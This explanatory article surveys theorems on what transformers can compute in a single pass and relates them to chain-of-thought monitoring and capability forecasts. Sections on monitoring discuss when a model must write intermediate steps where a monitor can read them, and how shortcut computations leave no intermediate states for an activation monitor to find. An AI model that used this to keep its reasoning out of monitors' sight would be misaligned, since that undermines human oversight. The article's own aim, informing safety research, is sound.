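# What the expressivity limits of transformers imply for safety monitoring and capability forecasts

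## What does it mean to say that a transformer cannot compute something?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. Over the past several years, computer scientists have proved theorems about what transformers can compute. The theorems deal with small, exactly defined tasks, such as deciding whether a row of bits contains an odd number of ones. Some establish that a transformer exists that does the task correctly on every input, and others establish that none does. AI safety researchers are interested in these theorems because a proved limit could settle questions that testing cannot. If a transformer provably cannot do a task internally, it must either do it in writing, where someone can read it, or not do it at all.

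"Cannot" has a narrower meaning in such a theorem than in ordinary speech. It means that no version of the model could do the task. A model may also fail because training didn't produce a version that can do it, or because it made a one-off error, but the theorems don't cover those cases.

### From tokens to a chain of thought

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An input layer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. A stack of layers then revises all the vectors. In each layer, one part, called attention, moves information between positions, and the other part works on each position separately.

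Attention is a weighted average. For each pair of positions i and j the network computes a score s(i, j) from the two vectors and its learned weights. It converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one,

α(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σ_k exp(s(i, k)),

and position i then receives the average of what all the positions j hold, each counted according to its share. Suppose the tokens are the bits 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and all the scores are equal. Every position receives the plain average, 0.4, and comparing that number with one half settles whether ones are in the majority. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, use essentially this construction to show that a single layer can compute majority.

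In models that generate text, each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions. A single pass is one run through all the layers, after which the vector at the last position determines the next token. Most of the theory is based on the combination of two properties: each layer processes all positions at once, and the number of layers stays the same however long the input is.

To produce more text, the model appends the new token to its input and runs again. The tokens it writes and reads back before answering are its chain of thought. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines this process as applying one function repeatedly. If F maps a string to a token, then the string w becomes w followed by F(w), and the model next applies F to that longer string. The weights do not change, but later passes can use results that earlier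 passes wrote down.

### Three small languages

Theorists usually pose tasks as formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. A machine recognises a language if it answers yes to every string in the set and no to every other string.

Parity is the set of bit strings with an odd number of ones. The string 11000 has two ones, so it is not in the set. Flipping any single bit changes whether a string belongs, so a machine that ignores even one bit will misclassify some strings. Balanced brackets is the set of strings, such as (())(), in which every bracket is properly matched. A string in this set must have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the closing brackets must never outnumber the opening ones when read from left to right. The string )( meets the first condition but not the second.

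The last example is some a's followed by as many b's, as in aaabbb. A machine that reads from left to right has to store how many a's it has read, and no fixed amount of memory is enough for that. For parity, it only has to store whether the count so far is odd or even. Parity is therefore the easier of the two on the Chomsky hierarchy, the traditional ranking of languages by the grammar or automaton they need. But parity is the harder one for a machine that reads the whole string at once. Only one string of length six qualifies, so such a machine can check in parallel that the first three symbols are a's and the last three are b's. Transformers also work in parallel, so Kolaitis and Sengupta prefer to measure them against circuits.

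### Expressivity, learnability and performance

A model's expressivity is the set of functions it can compute under some setting of its weights, whether or not training finds that setting. Proving that a function lies outside this set requires showing that every setting of the weights gives a wrong answer on at least one input.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity. Their proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of bits whose flipping would change the answer, averaged over all inputs of length n. Parity has an average sensitivity of exactly n, while that of any function a single layer computes grows no faster than √n times a power of log n, so a single layer must fail once inputs are long enough. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) had already shown that two layers are enough by constructing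 such a network by hand, though its position vectors depended on the total length of the input. The 2026 paper gives a four-layer design that drops this and several other impractical assumptions.

Yet training does not find these weights. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) described this mismatch as a disconnect between expressive capacity and learnability. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric account, treating every setting of the weights as a point in a space. On long inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function with many "calm" strings, where no single flip changes the answer. Parity has no calm strings, so the settings that compute it fill zero volume and a random starting point misses them. The same argument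 applies to the seemingly trivial task of deciding whether a string begins with a 1, since flipping the first bit always changes the answer. The theorem covers random starting points. Extending it to trained transformers relies partly on experiments, in which the bias towards calm functions persisted after training.

Training can also produce a model that fits the data but computes the wrong function. *Patterning* (2026) describes models trained on bracket strings of up to 40 tokens, where every unbalanced training example also had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could get a perfect training score either by checking nesting or by just comparing the two counts. Only strings like `)(`, which are unbalanced but have equal counts, show which rule it learned.

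Performance is how a particular model does on a particular test. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, found that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, gave the wrong parity for 11000 and accepted an unbalanced string of 11 brackets. There are only 32 five-bit strings, so no expressivity limit can explain the parity error. Newer models also fail on simple tasks, though less often. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on elementary tasks grouped in families of four near-identical prompts, with four tries at each prompt. The five best models solved every family at least once in the sixteen tries, but got all sixteen right for only 86% of families on average. In nearly a third of the failures on simple text procedures, the model worked out the correct result and then stated a different one.

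Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, using a chain of thought, on parity, brackets and two other tasks at problem sizes from 2 to 500. Success fell roughly exponentially with problem size, although each task has a quick step-by-step method. These models are well behind the current best, so the shape of the decline is more informative than the sizes at which it began.

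If a transformer design cannot express a function, training cannot find that function, and every model of that design will get some inputs wrong. But a failed test is weak evidence of an expressivity limit until someone has ruled out more ordinary causes.

### Circuits and the ladder of classes

A circuit is a network of simple gates, without loops, that turns input bits into an output bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which measures how many steps must happen in sequence. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so recognising a language requires a family of circuits, one per length. Circuit complexity classes limit how fast size and depth may grow with the input length n. In all the classes below, size may grow only polynomially, for example as n² or n³ but not as 2ⁿ.

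| Class | What the circuits may use | An everyday problem at this level |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth; AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs | Is any box on this form still blank? |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, so the circuit can count | Did more than half of the voters say yes? |
| NC1 | Two-input gates; depth grows as the logarithm of the input length | After this list of rearrangements, what order are the five cups in? |
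| P | Any depth, which amounts to an ordinary computer running for a polynomial number of steps | Can the rules in this grammar book produce this sentence? |

The cup problem, permutation tracking, illustrates what depth measures. Following a thousand rearrangements one after another takes a thousand steps. Merging neighbouring pairs of rearrangements into single ones, then merging the results in the same way, takes ten rounds because 2¹⁰ is just over a thousand. Doubling the number of rearrangements adds one round, but a constant-depth circuit can't add rounds as the input grows. Parity, by contrast, is in TC0, since counting gates can check in parallel whether the number of ones is exactly 1, exactly 3, exactly 5 and so on, and a final OR gate can combine the results.

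Each class contains the ones above it in the table. An earlier survey, *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023), notes that tracking permutations of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC1, so it lies outside TC0 if the two classes differ. Most theorists believe they do. As of August 2026, though, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question, and AC0 and TC0 were the only adjacent classes in the table proven to differ. Such proofs are difficult, and strong lower bounds are missing even for counting circuits of depth three, according to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026). This matters for transformers because a single pass stays within TC0 under the usual assumptions about numerical precision.

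### Statements about growth

All of these classes describe what happens as inputs get longer. For example, the theorem that parity lies outside AC0 now has a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. According to *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026), for every depth d and every polynomial limit on size, there is a length N beyond which no circuit within those limits computes parity. N depends on the limits and may be large.

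A depth-two circuit can compute the parity of a hundred bits by giving each string with an odd number of ones its own AND gate, but this takes 2⁹⁹ gates, far more than anyone could build. A depth-three circuit can split the bits into ten blocks of ten, compute the parity of each block and combine the results, using about eleven thousand gates. The theorem that parity is outside AC0 therefore makes no practical difference to an engineer checking a hundred bits. It guarantees only that, at any fixed depth, the number of gates needed eventually becomes impractical as the input grows.

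Limits on transformers have the same form. If no transformer can track permutations in a single pass, then for any setting of the weights the model will get some list of rearrangements wrong, but the theorem need not establish how long that list is or how common such lists are. In a larger model, the shortest such list may be longer. A theorem of this kind cannot show that a particular input is beyond every transformer, because a large enough network can store the answers to any finite set of questions.

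Such a theorem can be badly misleading as a guide to practice. Kövér and colleagues also consider transformers that must answer with at least a fixed margin of confidence at every input length, and whose layers include the small stabilising constant that practical software adds when it rescales vectors. They prove that, across unlimited lengths, such a transformer can recognise only trivial languages, where the answer is the same for every input. This rules out majority, which transformers learned reliably in their experiments.

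The theory allows inputs of any length, although every real model has a maximum. Strobl and colleagues argue that fixing a maximum length would make every language finite and collapse many of the classes into one, so the theory could no longer distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. They add that practical input lengths keep growing, and that transformers already fail to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 bits. The collapse of the classes is the better reason, because weights that compute parity exist and the failure is one of learning. Results about how a task's requirements grow with input length can show which tasks will eventually need more layers, more precision or more written steps, but not when.

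### What this has to do with monitoring

A monitor is a system that reads another model's inputs, reasoning, outputs or internal activity and flags misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) discusses monitors that read the chain of thought. When one flags a response, a developer can block it, substitute a safer action or look more closely. Two safety questions depend on expressivity limits. The first is what a model must write down. If a task needs more consecutive steps than the layers provide, the model has to pass intermediate results through tokens that a monitor can read, although the paper cautions that a reader is not guaranteed to understand them. The second is which capabilities forecasters can rule out, since a capability that no setting of the weights provides would need no testing. Both questions call for "cannot" in the expressivity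 sense, because a different training method may overcome a learnability barrier and the next release may pass a test that the last one failed.

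## What can a transformer compute in a single pass?

Which steps a model has to write down depends on what it can compute in a single pass. Theorists reached the usual upper bound, TC0 (constant-depth circuits that can count), by first studying simplified models of attention, whose limits they can describe more exactly.

### Attention that picks one position

Each layer of a transformer usually contains several attention units, called heads, and each head computes its own scores. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, studied hard attention, where a head takes information only from the highest-scoring position. Hahn proved that no transformer of this kind recognises parity or balanced brackets, whatever numbers and functions its layers use.

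The proof fixes some of the input symbols so that the output stops depending on nearly all the others. Suppose that many heads would give their highest possible attention score to a 1 at position 7. Fixing a 1 there makes all those heads attend to position 7, whatever the other symbols are. Hahn showed that fixing a small fraction of the symbols this way leaves every first-layer head dependent on only a bounded number of inputs. The first layer is then just a lookup on a few symbols, so the proof can treat it as part of the input layer and repeat the argument on the next layer. Because the number of layers is constant, the process ends with an output that depends on at most c symbols, where c does not grow with input length, while (say) 90% of the symbols are still free to vary.

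The network therefore cannot compute parity, because flipping a free symbol that has no effect on its output still changes the correct answer. For brackets, Hahn first fills the first fifth of the string with opening brackets and the last fifth with closing ones. The middle can still make the string balanced or unbalanced, but the output depends on too few symbols to distinguish the two cases.

The argument doesn't work for languages where a few symbols can determine the answer. A single 0 rules a string out of the set of all-ones strings, and a single a in the second half rules it out of the set of strings like aaabbb, where a run of a's is followed by an equal number of b's. Hard attention can recognise both sets by searching for a symbol that rules the string out.

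Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, generalised Hahn's result by placing all such transformers inside AC0, which contains neither parity nor balanced brackets. On inputs of length n, each vector in the network takes only polynomially many values, so a small circuit can tabulate every comparison between two scores. Attention selects position j if its score beats every other position's, which one AND gate can check, so the circuit never needs to count. The class still includes non-trivial languages such as palindromes, which Hao and colleagues show can be recognised by a two-layer network with one head. Its first layer compares each symbol with the one at the mirror-image position, and its second searches for a mismatch.

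### An exact description

An upper bound like AC0 shows what a model can't do, but the model may be able to do much less than the bound allows. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) identifies exactly what one design can recognize. In the basic version of this design, heads use hard attention, each position attends only to other positions on one side of it, and there are no position vectors.

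A star-free language is a set of strings that can be built from single symbols using union, concatenation and complement (all strings not in a given set), without a repetition operator. The strings ab, abab, ababab and so on form a star-free language because we can define them without repetition, as the strings of a's and b's that start with a, end with b, and never contain aa or bb. The strings aa, aaaa, aaaaaa and so on don't form a star-free language, because membership depends on whether the length is even.

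The proof translates between transformers and linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "every symbol since the last # has been a b". A head that finds the most recent position meeting some condition does the job of the operator "since", and any formula built from such operators compiles into layers. Once the two are equivalent, decades of results about the logic apply to the transformers:

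- More layers always help. With k + 1 layers, a transformer can check whether a string of a's, b's and c's contains k + 1 a's in a row after deleting the c's. With k layers it can't.
- Letting a position attend to itself, as standard transformers do, weakens this design. It can no longer distinguish one a from several in a row.
- Position vectors made from sine waves with rational frequencies extend the class to all the regular languages in AC0. (A language is regular if a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise it.) Parity is regular but outside AC0, so it stays out of reach.

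This design can handle brackets nested to a fixed maximum depth, because they form a star-free language. That probably covers most of the nesting in ordinary text. But Yang and colleagues state that none of their results apply to soft attention, the weighted average that real models use.

### Averaging makes counting possible

Attention is slightly more realistic if a head averages over all the positions that tie for the highest score. Hao and colleagues point out that such a head can compute majority and recognise balanced brackets, which are both outside AC0. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* showed that transformers with this kind of attention stay inside TC0 when they use floating-point numbers.

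Soft attention can also compute parity. Hahn proved that, with soft attention, changing one symbol of a length-n input changes the final vector by at most a constant divided by n. This limits how confident the network can be on long inputs, but it can still be right every time with very little confidence. Readers often mistakenly think the theorem rules out parity, and the paper's abstract encourages this by describing strong limitations "across both soft and hard attention". Hahn noted that proving limits on soft attention's accuracy as strong as those for hard attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

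For example, Chiang and Cholak built by hand a two-layer network that computes parity, which is whether a string has an even or odd number of ones. If the string is 11000, a start token occupies position 0 and the bits occupy positions 1 to 5. The first layer averages over all six positions to get 2/6, the fraction that hold a one. It uses this fraction to mark the position whose number equals the number of ones, which here is position 2. In the second layer, one head gives slightly more weight to even positions and another gives slightly more to odd ones. Comparing the two heads' outputs shows whether the marked position is even or odd, and therefore whether the number of ones is.

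When the length n, counting the start token, is even, the final score is

±2 tanh(c) / n²,

where c sets how strongly the two heads favour their positions, and a positive score means "odd". For 11000 the network puts the probability of "odd" just below one half, and never lower than about 0.486. At n = 1,000 the probability differs from one half by at most 0.0000005. The network nevertheless made no errors when Chiang and Cholak ran it on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, can restore full confidence at every length, but only without the small stabilising constant that practical software adds.

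### Why soft attention stays inside TC0

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves the main upper bound for realistic transformers. It assumes that every value in the network has at most c log n bits, where n is the input length and c is a constant. That is enough to store a position's index, but too little to pack a long input into one vector. Real hardware uses a fixed number of bits, such as 16 or 32, but theorists often avoid assuming this because, as Strobl and colleagues explain, equal attention weights of 1/n would all round to zero for a long enough input.

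The proof builds a circuit that simulates the transformer. Most of the transformer's operations involve only a few numbers at a time: computing a score, multiplying, dividing, or running the part of a layer that works on each position separately. Each is a function of O(log n) bits, so the circuit can compute it with a lookup table. A function of c log n bits has 2^(c log n) = n^c possible inputs. The table has one AND gate for each possible input and OR gates that assemble the output, so its depth is three, counting the NOT gates. With 1,024 tokens and 20 input bits, the table needs about a million AND gates, and this number grows only polynomially with n.

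Only the sums in attention combine information from all n positions. Here the circuit needs threshold gates, which check whether at least k of their inputs are on and which circuits can build from majority gates. With these it can add n numbers of this size, to the required precision, in some constant depth s. One layer then requires:

| Step | Circuit depth |
|---|---|
| Compute all the scores in parallel | 3 |
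| Add them up to get the normalising total | s |
| Divide each score by the total and multiply by the vector at that position | 3 |
| Add up the results | s |
| Run the rest of the layer at each position | 3 |

Each layer adds 9 + 2s to the circuit depth and the input layer adds 3, so a transformer with L layers needs a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)L. This depth does not depend on the input length n. For an 80-layer model, it is 723 + 160s whether the input has a hundred tokens or a million.

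Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that one small program can generate these circuits for every input length. Without this condition, called uniformity, a circuit family can include a different hard-coded answer for each length, and some families "solve" problems that no algorithm can. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Parallelism makes large-scale training practical, so if they are right, a replacement architecture that trains as efficiently would have similar limits too.

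### A tighter bound for fixed precision

Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023), in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, did fix the number of bits, and obtained a smaller class. They showed that, with this restriction, transformers where every position can attend to every other recognise only languages definable in a logic called FOC[+;MOD]. Its formulas can count the positions that have some property, add and compare counts, and test a position's remainder after division by a fixed number. A formula can require twice as many ones as zeros, but no formula can express that one position comes before another.

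As a result, the logic cannot define the set of strings with some zeros followed by as many ones. Each formula uses only finitely many remainders, so for some number M it treats positions M apart identically. If we start with M zeros followed by M ones and swap the symbols at positions 1 and M + 1, the formula has the same truth value for both strings, but only the original belongs to the set. A TC0 circuit can recognise this set, so the logic is strictly weaker than TC0. In the other direction, Chiang and colleagues proved that every language definable in the logic can be recognised by a transformer with unlimited precision.

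This seems to conflict with the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta, which puts fixed-precision transformers inside AC0. The logic can define the set of strings with equal numbers of zeros and ones, which is outside AC0. The discrepancy probably comes from when the network rounds. Chiang and colleagues assume that it computes each average exactly and rounds afterwards. If it rounds along the way, small attention weights round to zero and the network can no longer count over long inputs.

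| How attention works | Precision and position information | What a single pass can recognise | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one position | Any | Only languages in AC0 | Hao and colleagues |
| Picks one position, to one side only | No position vectors | Exactly the star-free languages | Yang and colleagues |
| Picks one position, to one side only | Sine waves with rational frequencies | Exactly the regular languages in AC0 | Yang and colleagues |
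| Averages over ties | Floating-point numbers | Only languages in TC0 | *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) |
| Soft | Fixed number of bits, with exact averages | Only languages in FOC[+;MOD], strictly inside TC0 | Chiang and colleagues |
| Soft, or averages over ties | Fixed number of bits | Only languages in AC0 | Kolaitis and Sengupta |
| Any kind | Bits grow as log n | Only languages in TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal |

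The last two bounds are close to tight. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that these transformers capture all of AC0 and all of TC0, respectively, if the length of the vectors can grow polynomially with the length of the input.

### Constant depth is not the same as weak

TC0 contains a lot of everyday computation. Circuits in this class can add, multiply and divide n-bit numbers. William Hesse proved the division result in 2001, and *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) cites his theorem. TC0 circuits can also sort a list by comparing every pair of items at once, counting how many items are smaller than each one, and using that count as the item's position (with some rule for ties).

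The algorithm can be in the input instead of the weights. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that takes a description of a TC0 circuit and some data as input, and computes the circuit's output on that data. A suitable prompt could therefore supply a constant-depth algorithm that the model did not learn in training.

TC0 seems to exclude computations in which many steps depend on one another and cannot be collapsed into fewer steps. The standard example is permutation tracking.

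### Tracking five cups

Put five cups in a row, labelled ABCDE, and allow two moves. S swaps the first two cups, and R takes the first cup and puts it at the end. Applying S, R, S, R gives

ABCDE → BACDE → ACDEB → CADEB → ADEBC.

The order of the moves matters. S followed by R gives ACDEB, while R followed by S gives CBDEA. So unlike parity, which depends only on the number of ones, the final order of the letters can't be worked out just from how many times each move occurs.

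We can also get the answer by combining the moves first, which doesn't require knowing the cups' current order. "S then R" always leaves the first cup in place and sends the second to the end. Call this combined move M. Doing M twice leaves the first cup in place and sends the next two to the end, which turns ABCDE into ADEBC, as before.

This makes the pairwise merging described earlier possible. For 1,024 moves, merging takes 10 rounds instead of 1,023 consecutive compositions. The total number of compositions is still 1,023 (512 in the first round, 256 in the second, down to 1 in the last), but those within a round don't depend on one another.

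A 1986 theorem by David Barrington explains why permutation tracking is among the hardest problems in NC1. He proved that any circuit of two-input gates with depth d can be converted into a list of at most 4^d instructions, or about a million for depth 10. Each instruction reads one input bit and, depending on its value, applies one of two rearrangements to five objects. The full list returns every object to its starting place if the circuit outputs 0, and moves the objects round a fixed five-way cycle if it outputs 1. In NC1, d is at most a constant times log n, so the list has polynomial length.

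The main step is constructing a list for an AND gate. Suppose list P performs the cycle σ if condition A holds and otherwise changes nothing, and list Q does the same with the cycle τ and condition B. The combined list runs P, then Q, then the reverse of P, then the reverse of Q. If either condition fails, everything cancels. If both hold, the result is σ, τ, σ⁻¹, τ⁻¹, and with five objects one can choose σ and τ so that this is again a five-way cycle, which the next gate can use. Each gate on a path multiplies the length by at most four, which gives the 4^d bound. With four objects or fewer, the construction fails after a few levels because everything cancels whether or not the conditions hold.

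A transformer that tracked five cups in a single pass could therefore be used to build a constant-depth solution to every problem in NC1. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and log n precision can track the cups for lists of every length.

### Shortcuts through long computations

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, extended the merging idea to every finite automaton. An automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads one symbol at a time and updates its state by a fixed rule,

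q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t),

where q_t is the state after t symbols and σ_t is the symbol it has just read. Each symbol acts as a function from old states to new ones, and a transformer can merge these functions in pairs just as one can merge moves of the cups. Liu and colleagues proved that a number of layers proportional to log T is always enough for T symbols, with vectors whose length is proportional to the number of states. They call any solution whose depth grows more slowly than T a shortcut.

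Many automata have even shallower shortcuts, whose depth doesn't grow with T. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem shows that automata can be broken into simple components, much as numbers can be factored into primes. A large class, called solvable automata, needs only counters that wrap around and memory cells that an input can reset. One transformer layer can simulate either component, and the number of layers required depends only on the number of states. Parity belongs to this class, and so does tracking three or four cups, even though order matters there too, but tracking five cups does not. Two layers are enough to track a walker in a corridor with a wall at each end, however long the corridor or the walk.

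Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training led shallow transformers to shortcut solutions for a wide range of automata, though these often failed on lengths not seen in training. Shortcuts matter for monitoring a model's internal activity because a network can compute the outcome of a process without representing every stage of it. For example, when pairwise merging computes only the final order of the cups after 1,024 moves, it never works out their order after move 500, so a monitor cannot find that order in the network's activity.

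### How much an extra layer buys

The logarithmic construction of Liu and colleagues needs different weights for each input length and leaves out some standard components. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, removed both limitations. For any regular language, they construct a single set of weights that works at every length. On an input of length n, the transformer runs a block of eight layers about log₂ n times, followed by nine final layers. A similar design can determine whether a path connects two points in a network. An ordinary transformer can implement these designs by using separate layers for the repetitions, and is then correct up to a maximum input length that grows exponentially with depth.

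The paper's introduction and main theorem imply different rates at which the maximum input length grows with depth. According to the introduction, 32 layers are enough for regular languages on strings of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers, as in the older open model Llama 3.1 70B, are enough for 440,000. The 48 extra layers double the maximum length twelve times, which is four layers per doubling, or about 19% more length per layer. But the eight-layer block in the main theorem implies eight layers per doubling, or about 9% per layer, and by that calculation 80 layers are enough for only 256 symbols. For finding paths, the introduction's figures imply two layers per doubling. All of these numbers describe particular constructions, so a cleverer design might need fewer layers.

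Width is a poor substitute for depth. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers could recognize the hardest regular languages only if its width grew faster than any polynomial in the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers on such languages, and the required depth grew roughly with the logarithm of the input length, as the theory predicts.

Modest increases in depth therefore let a transformer track permutations over much longer lists. Twelve more layers would make the longest manageable list eight times as long if each doubling in length takes four layers, and nearly three times as long if it takes eight.

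## Which of these limits are proved, and which rest on conjectures?

The claim that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't track five cups as they are shuffled depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different classes. The theorem that hard attention can't compute parity doesn't depend on any conjecture. A third group of results, about how fast any program can compute attention, relied on a conjecture that AI systems refuted in October 2026, but a weaker conjecture still supports them.

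| Limit | What it assumes | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard attention cannot compute parity | Nothing unproved | Theorem |
| One narrow layer cannot compose two long functions | Nothing unproved | Theorem |
| L narrow layers cannot do L compositions in a row | Nothing unproved | Theorem, for models that read left to right |
| No fixed number of layers can track five cups | TC0 ≠ NC1 | Apparently still open |
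| No fixed number of layers can check a sentence against any given grammar | TC0 ≠ P | Apparently still open |
| No algorithm can closely approximate attention in much less than quadratic time | Formerly the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, now the orthogonal vectors hypothesis | The first is false, the second open |
| No model that runs in much less than quadratic time can find the most similar pair of documents | The orthogonal vectors hypothesis | Open |

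### Counting the bits that attention can carry

The limits on hard attention follow from theorems about AC0 from the 1980s. Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that computing the parity of N bits with a depth-h circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates takes at least 2^(c·N^(1/(h−1))) gates, where c is a positive constant (Chukhin 2026, *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*). Real models use soft attention, which can count, so these theorems don't apply to them directly. Most of the unconditional limits on soft attention come from communication arguments, which are based on how much information can pass from one part of the input to another.

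Suppose a text lists the boss of each of n people, then the landlord of each of them, and everyone named is one of the same n people. It ends with a question: who is the landlord of Ana's boss? Answering it means computing f(g(x)), where g gives a person's boss and f gives a person's landlord. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that a single layer fails at this whenever

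H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n,

where H is the number of attention heads, d is the number of values in the vector each head returns, and p is the number of bits per value.

The left side is the maximum number of bits that the landlord list can contribute to the answer. Each head takes a weighted average over the whole text. The list contributes d numbers for its weighted sum and one more for its total weight. With only one layer, these numbers can't depend on who Ana's boss is, because that fact is elsewhere in the text and no earlier layer has copied it into the list. Ana's boss could be any of the n people, so the same bits must be enough to determine everyone's landlord. Specifying n landlords, each chosen from n people, takes n log₂ n bits.

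Llama 3.1 70B has 64 heads per layer, and each returns 128 numbers of 16 bits. One such layer can carry 64 × 129 × 16 = 132,096 bits, so the bound takes effect at about 10,000 people. At seven tokens per statement, two lists of that length take 140,000 tokens, more than the model's window of about 128,000. Even past the threshold, the guaranteed error rate is modest. Peng and colleagues showed that with n people, a layer that falls R bits short gets at least R/(3n log₂ n) of random questions wrong. This minimum is about 18% for 20,000 people and never exceeds a third.

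A second layer removes the obstacle, since the first can find Ana's boss and the second can look up the landlord. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extends the argument to deeper networks. It proves that for any fixed L, a transformer with L layers needs vectors whose length grows as a power of the input length to do L compositions in a row. With L + 1 layers, exponentially shorter vectors are enough. The proof depends on each position receiving information only from earlier ones, as in models that generate text. When every position can see every other, far fewer layers are enough.

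This limit on narrow networks doesn't rest on any conjecture, but it rules out little in practice. The exponent in the bound shrinks so quickly with depth that, for an 80-layer model, the bound excludes nothing on any input that anyone could write down. It also doesn't show that composition is outside TC0, because a constant-depth circuit can easily do a fixed number of lookups.

Some problems are also provably outside the version of TC0 that describes transformers. In this version, one small program generates the circuits for every input length, so a computer whose memory grows only as log n can simulate them. The space hierarchy theorem proves that such a computer can't solve every problem that can be solved with polynomial memory. The hardest of those problems include deciding whether formulas such as "for every x there is a y such that for every z..." are true, so no single-pass transformer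 with log n precision can decide them all. This doesn't help much with monitoring. A chain of thought of reasonable length probably couldn't solve these problems either, so they don't show what a model would have to write down. Showing that requires problems that are easy step by step but hard in a single pass, and the theory still relies on conjectures for those.

### TC0 against the classes above it

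Kolaitis and Sengupta listed TC0 versus P as open in August 2026. A proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would also separate TC0 from P, so TC0 versus NC1 was open too. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems last checked on 10 August 2026, also lists the separation of TC0 from NC1 as unproved.

Evidence from August may be out of date, because in October and November AI systems settled a series of old questions in complexity theory, including VP versus VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, discussed the VP ≠ VNP proofs on 24 November without mentioning any result on TC0. On 3 December, Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that P versus NP was open and that he saw no good approaches to it. His post doesn't settle whether TC0 differs from NC1,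 since a proof that they differ would leave P versus NP open. But such a proof would have been big news, so the question was probably still open in early December.

The known lower bounds are very weak. According to *TC0 wires*, a depth-d circuit of counting gates needs about n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires to compute parity, with c ≈ 2.41. At depth 10 the exponent is 1.00015. Ignoring constant factors, a circuit with a million input bits would need only 0.2% more wires than bits. Yet a slightly better bound would show that TC0 and NC1 differ. It would be enough to prove the same formula for every c above 1, for one of the hardest problems in NC1.

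One reason for the lack of progress is the natural proofs barrier. Many lower-bound proofs use an efficiently testable property that random functions have and functions with small circuits lack. But TC0 circuits can probably compute pseudorandom functions, which no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. If so, no proof of this type can show that a function needs large TC0 circuits. Aaronson notes that the proofs of VP ≠ VNP end in diagonalization, a much older technique that should avoid the barrier. It is unclear whether the same approach works for TC0, but the barrier is now a weaker reason to expect the question to stay open than it was a year ago.

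If TC0 ≠ NC1 were proved, the result on five cups would become a theorem, and so would Merrill and Sabharwal's result that width is a poor substitute for depth. A refutation would matter more, because if TC0 equalled NC1, a transformer with a fixed number of layers could track the cups, provided its vectors could grow polynomially with the input. The upper bound on transformers would still be true, but it would no longer imply that tracking long lists of rearrangements requires extra layers or written steps. If TC0 equalled P, the same would hold for every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Training might still fail to find such networks, and they might be too large to build, but a safety argument would have to rest on those practical obstacles.

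### The hypotheses that fell in 2026

The conjectures refuted this autumn are about running time. The k-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause joins up to k variables or their negations with "or". Trying every assignment to n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) holds that 3-SAT requires time 2^(cn) for some c > 0. The strong version (SETH) holds that exhaustive search is essentially optimal, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n).

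OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had found an algorithm that takes time

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

for every fixed k, up to polynomial factors. The exponent grows more slowly than any constant times n, so ETH is false. SETH implies ETH, so it is false too, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). OpenAI supplied a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that also refutes both, and Anthropic released its own refutation. By late November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary 18-page proof, which Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes.

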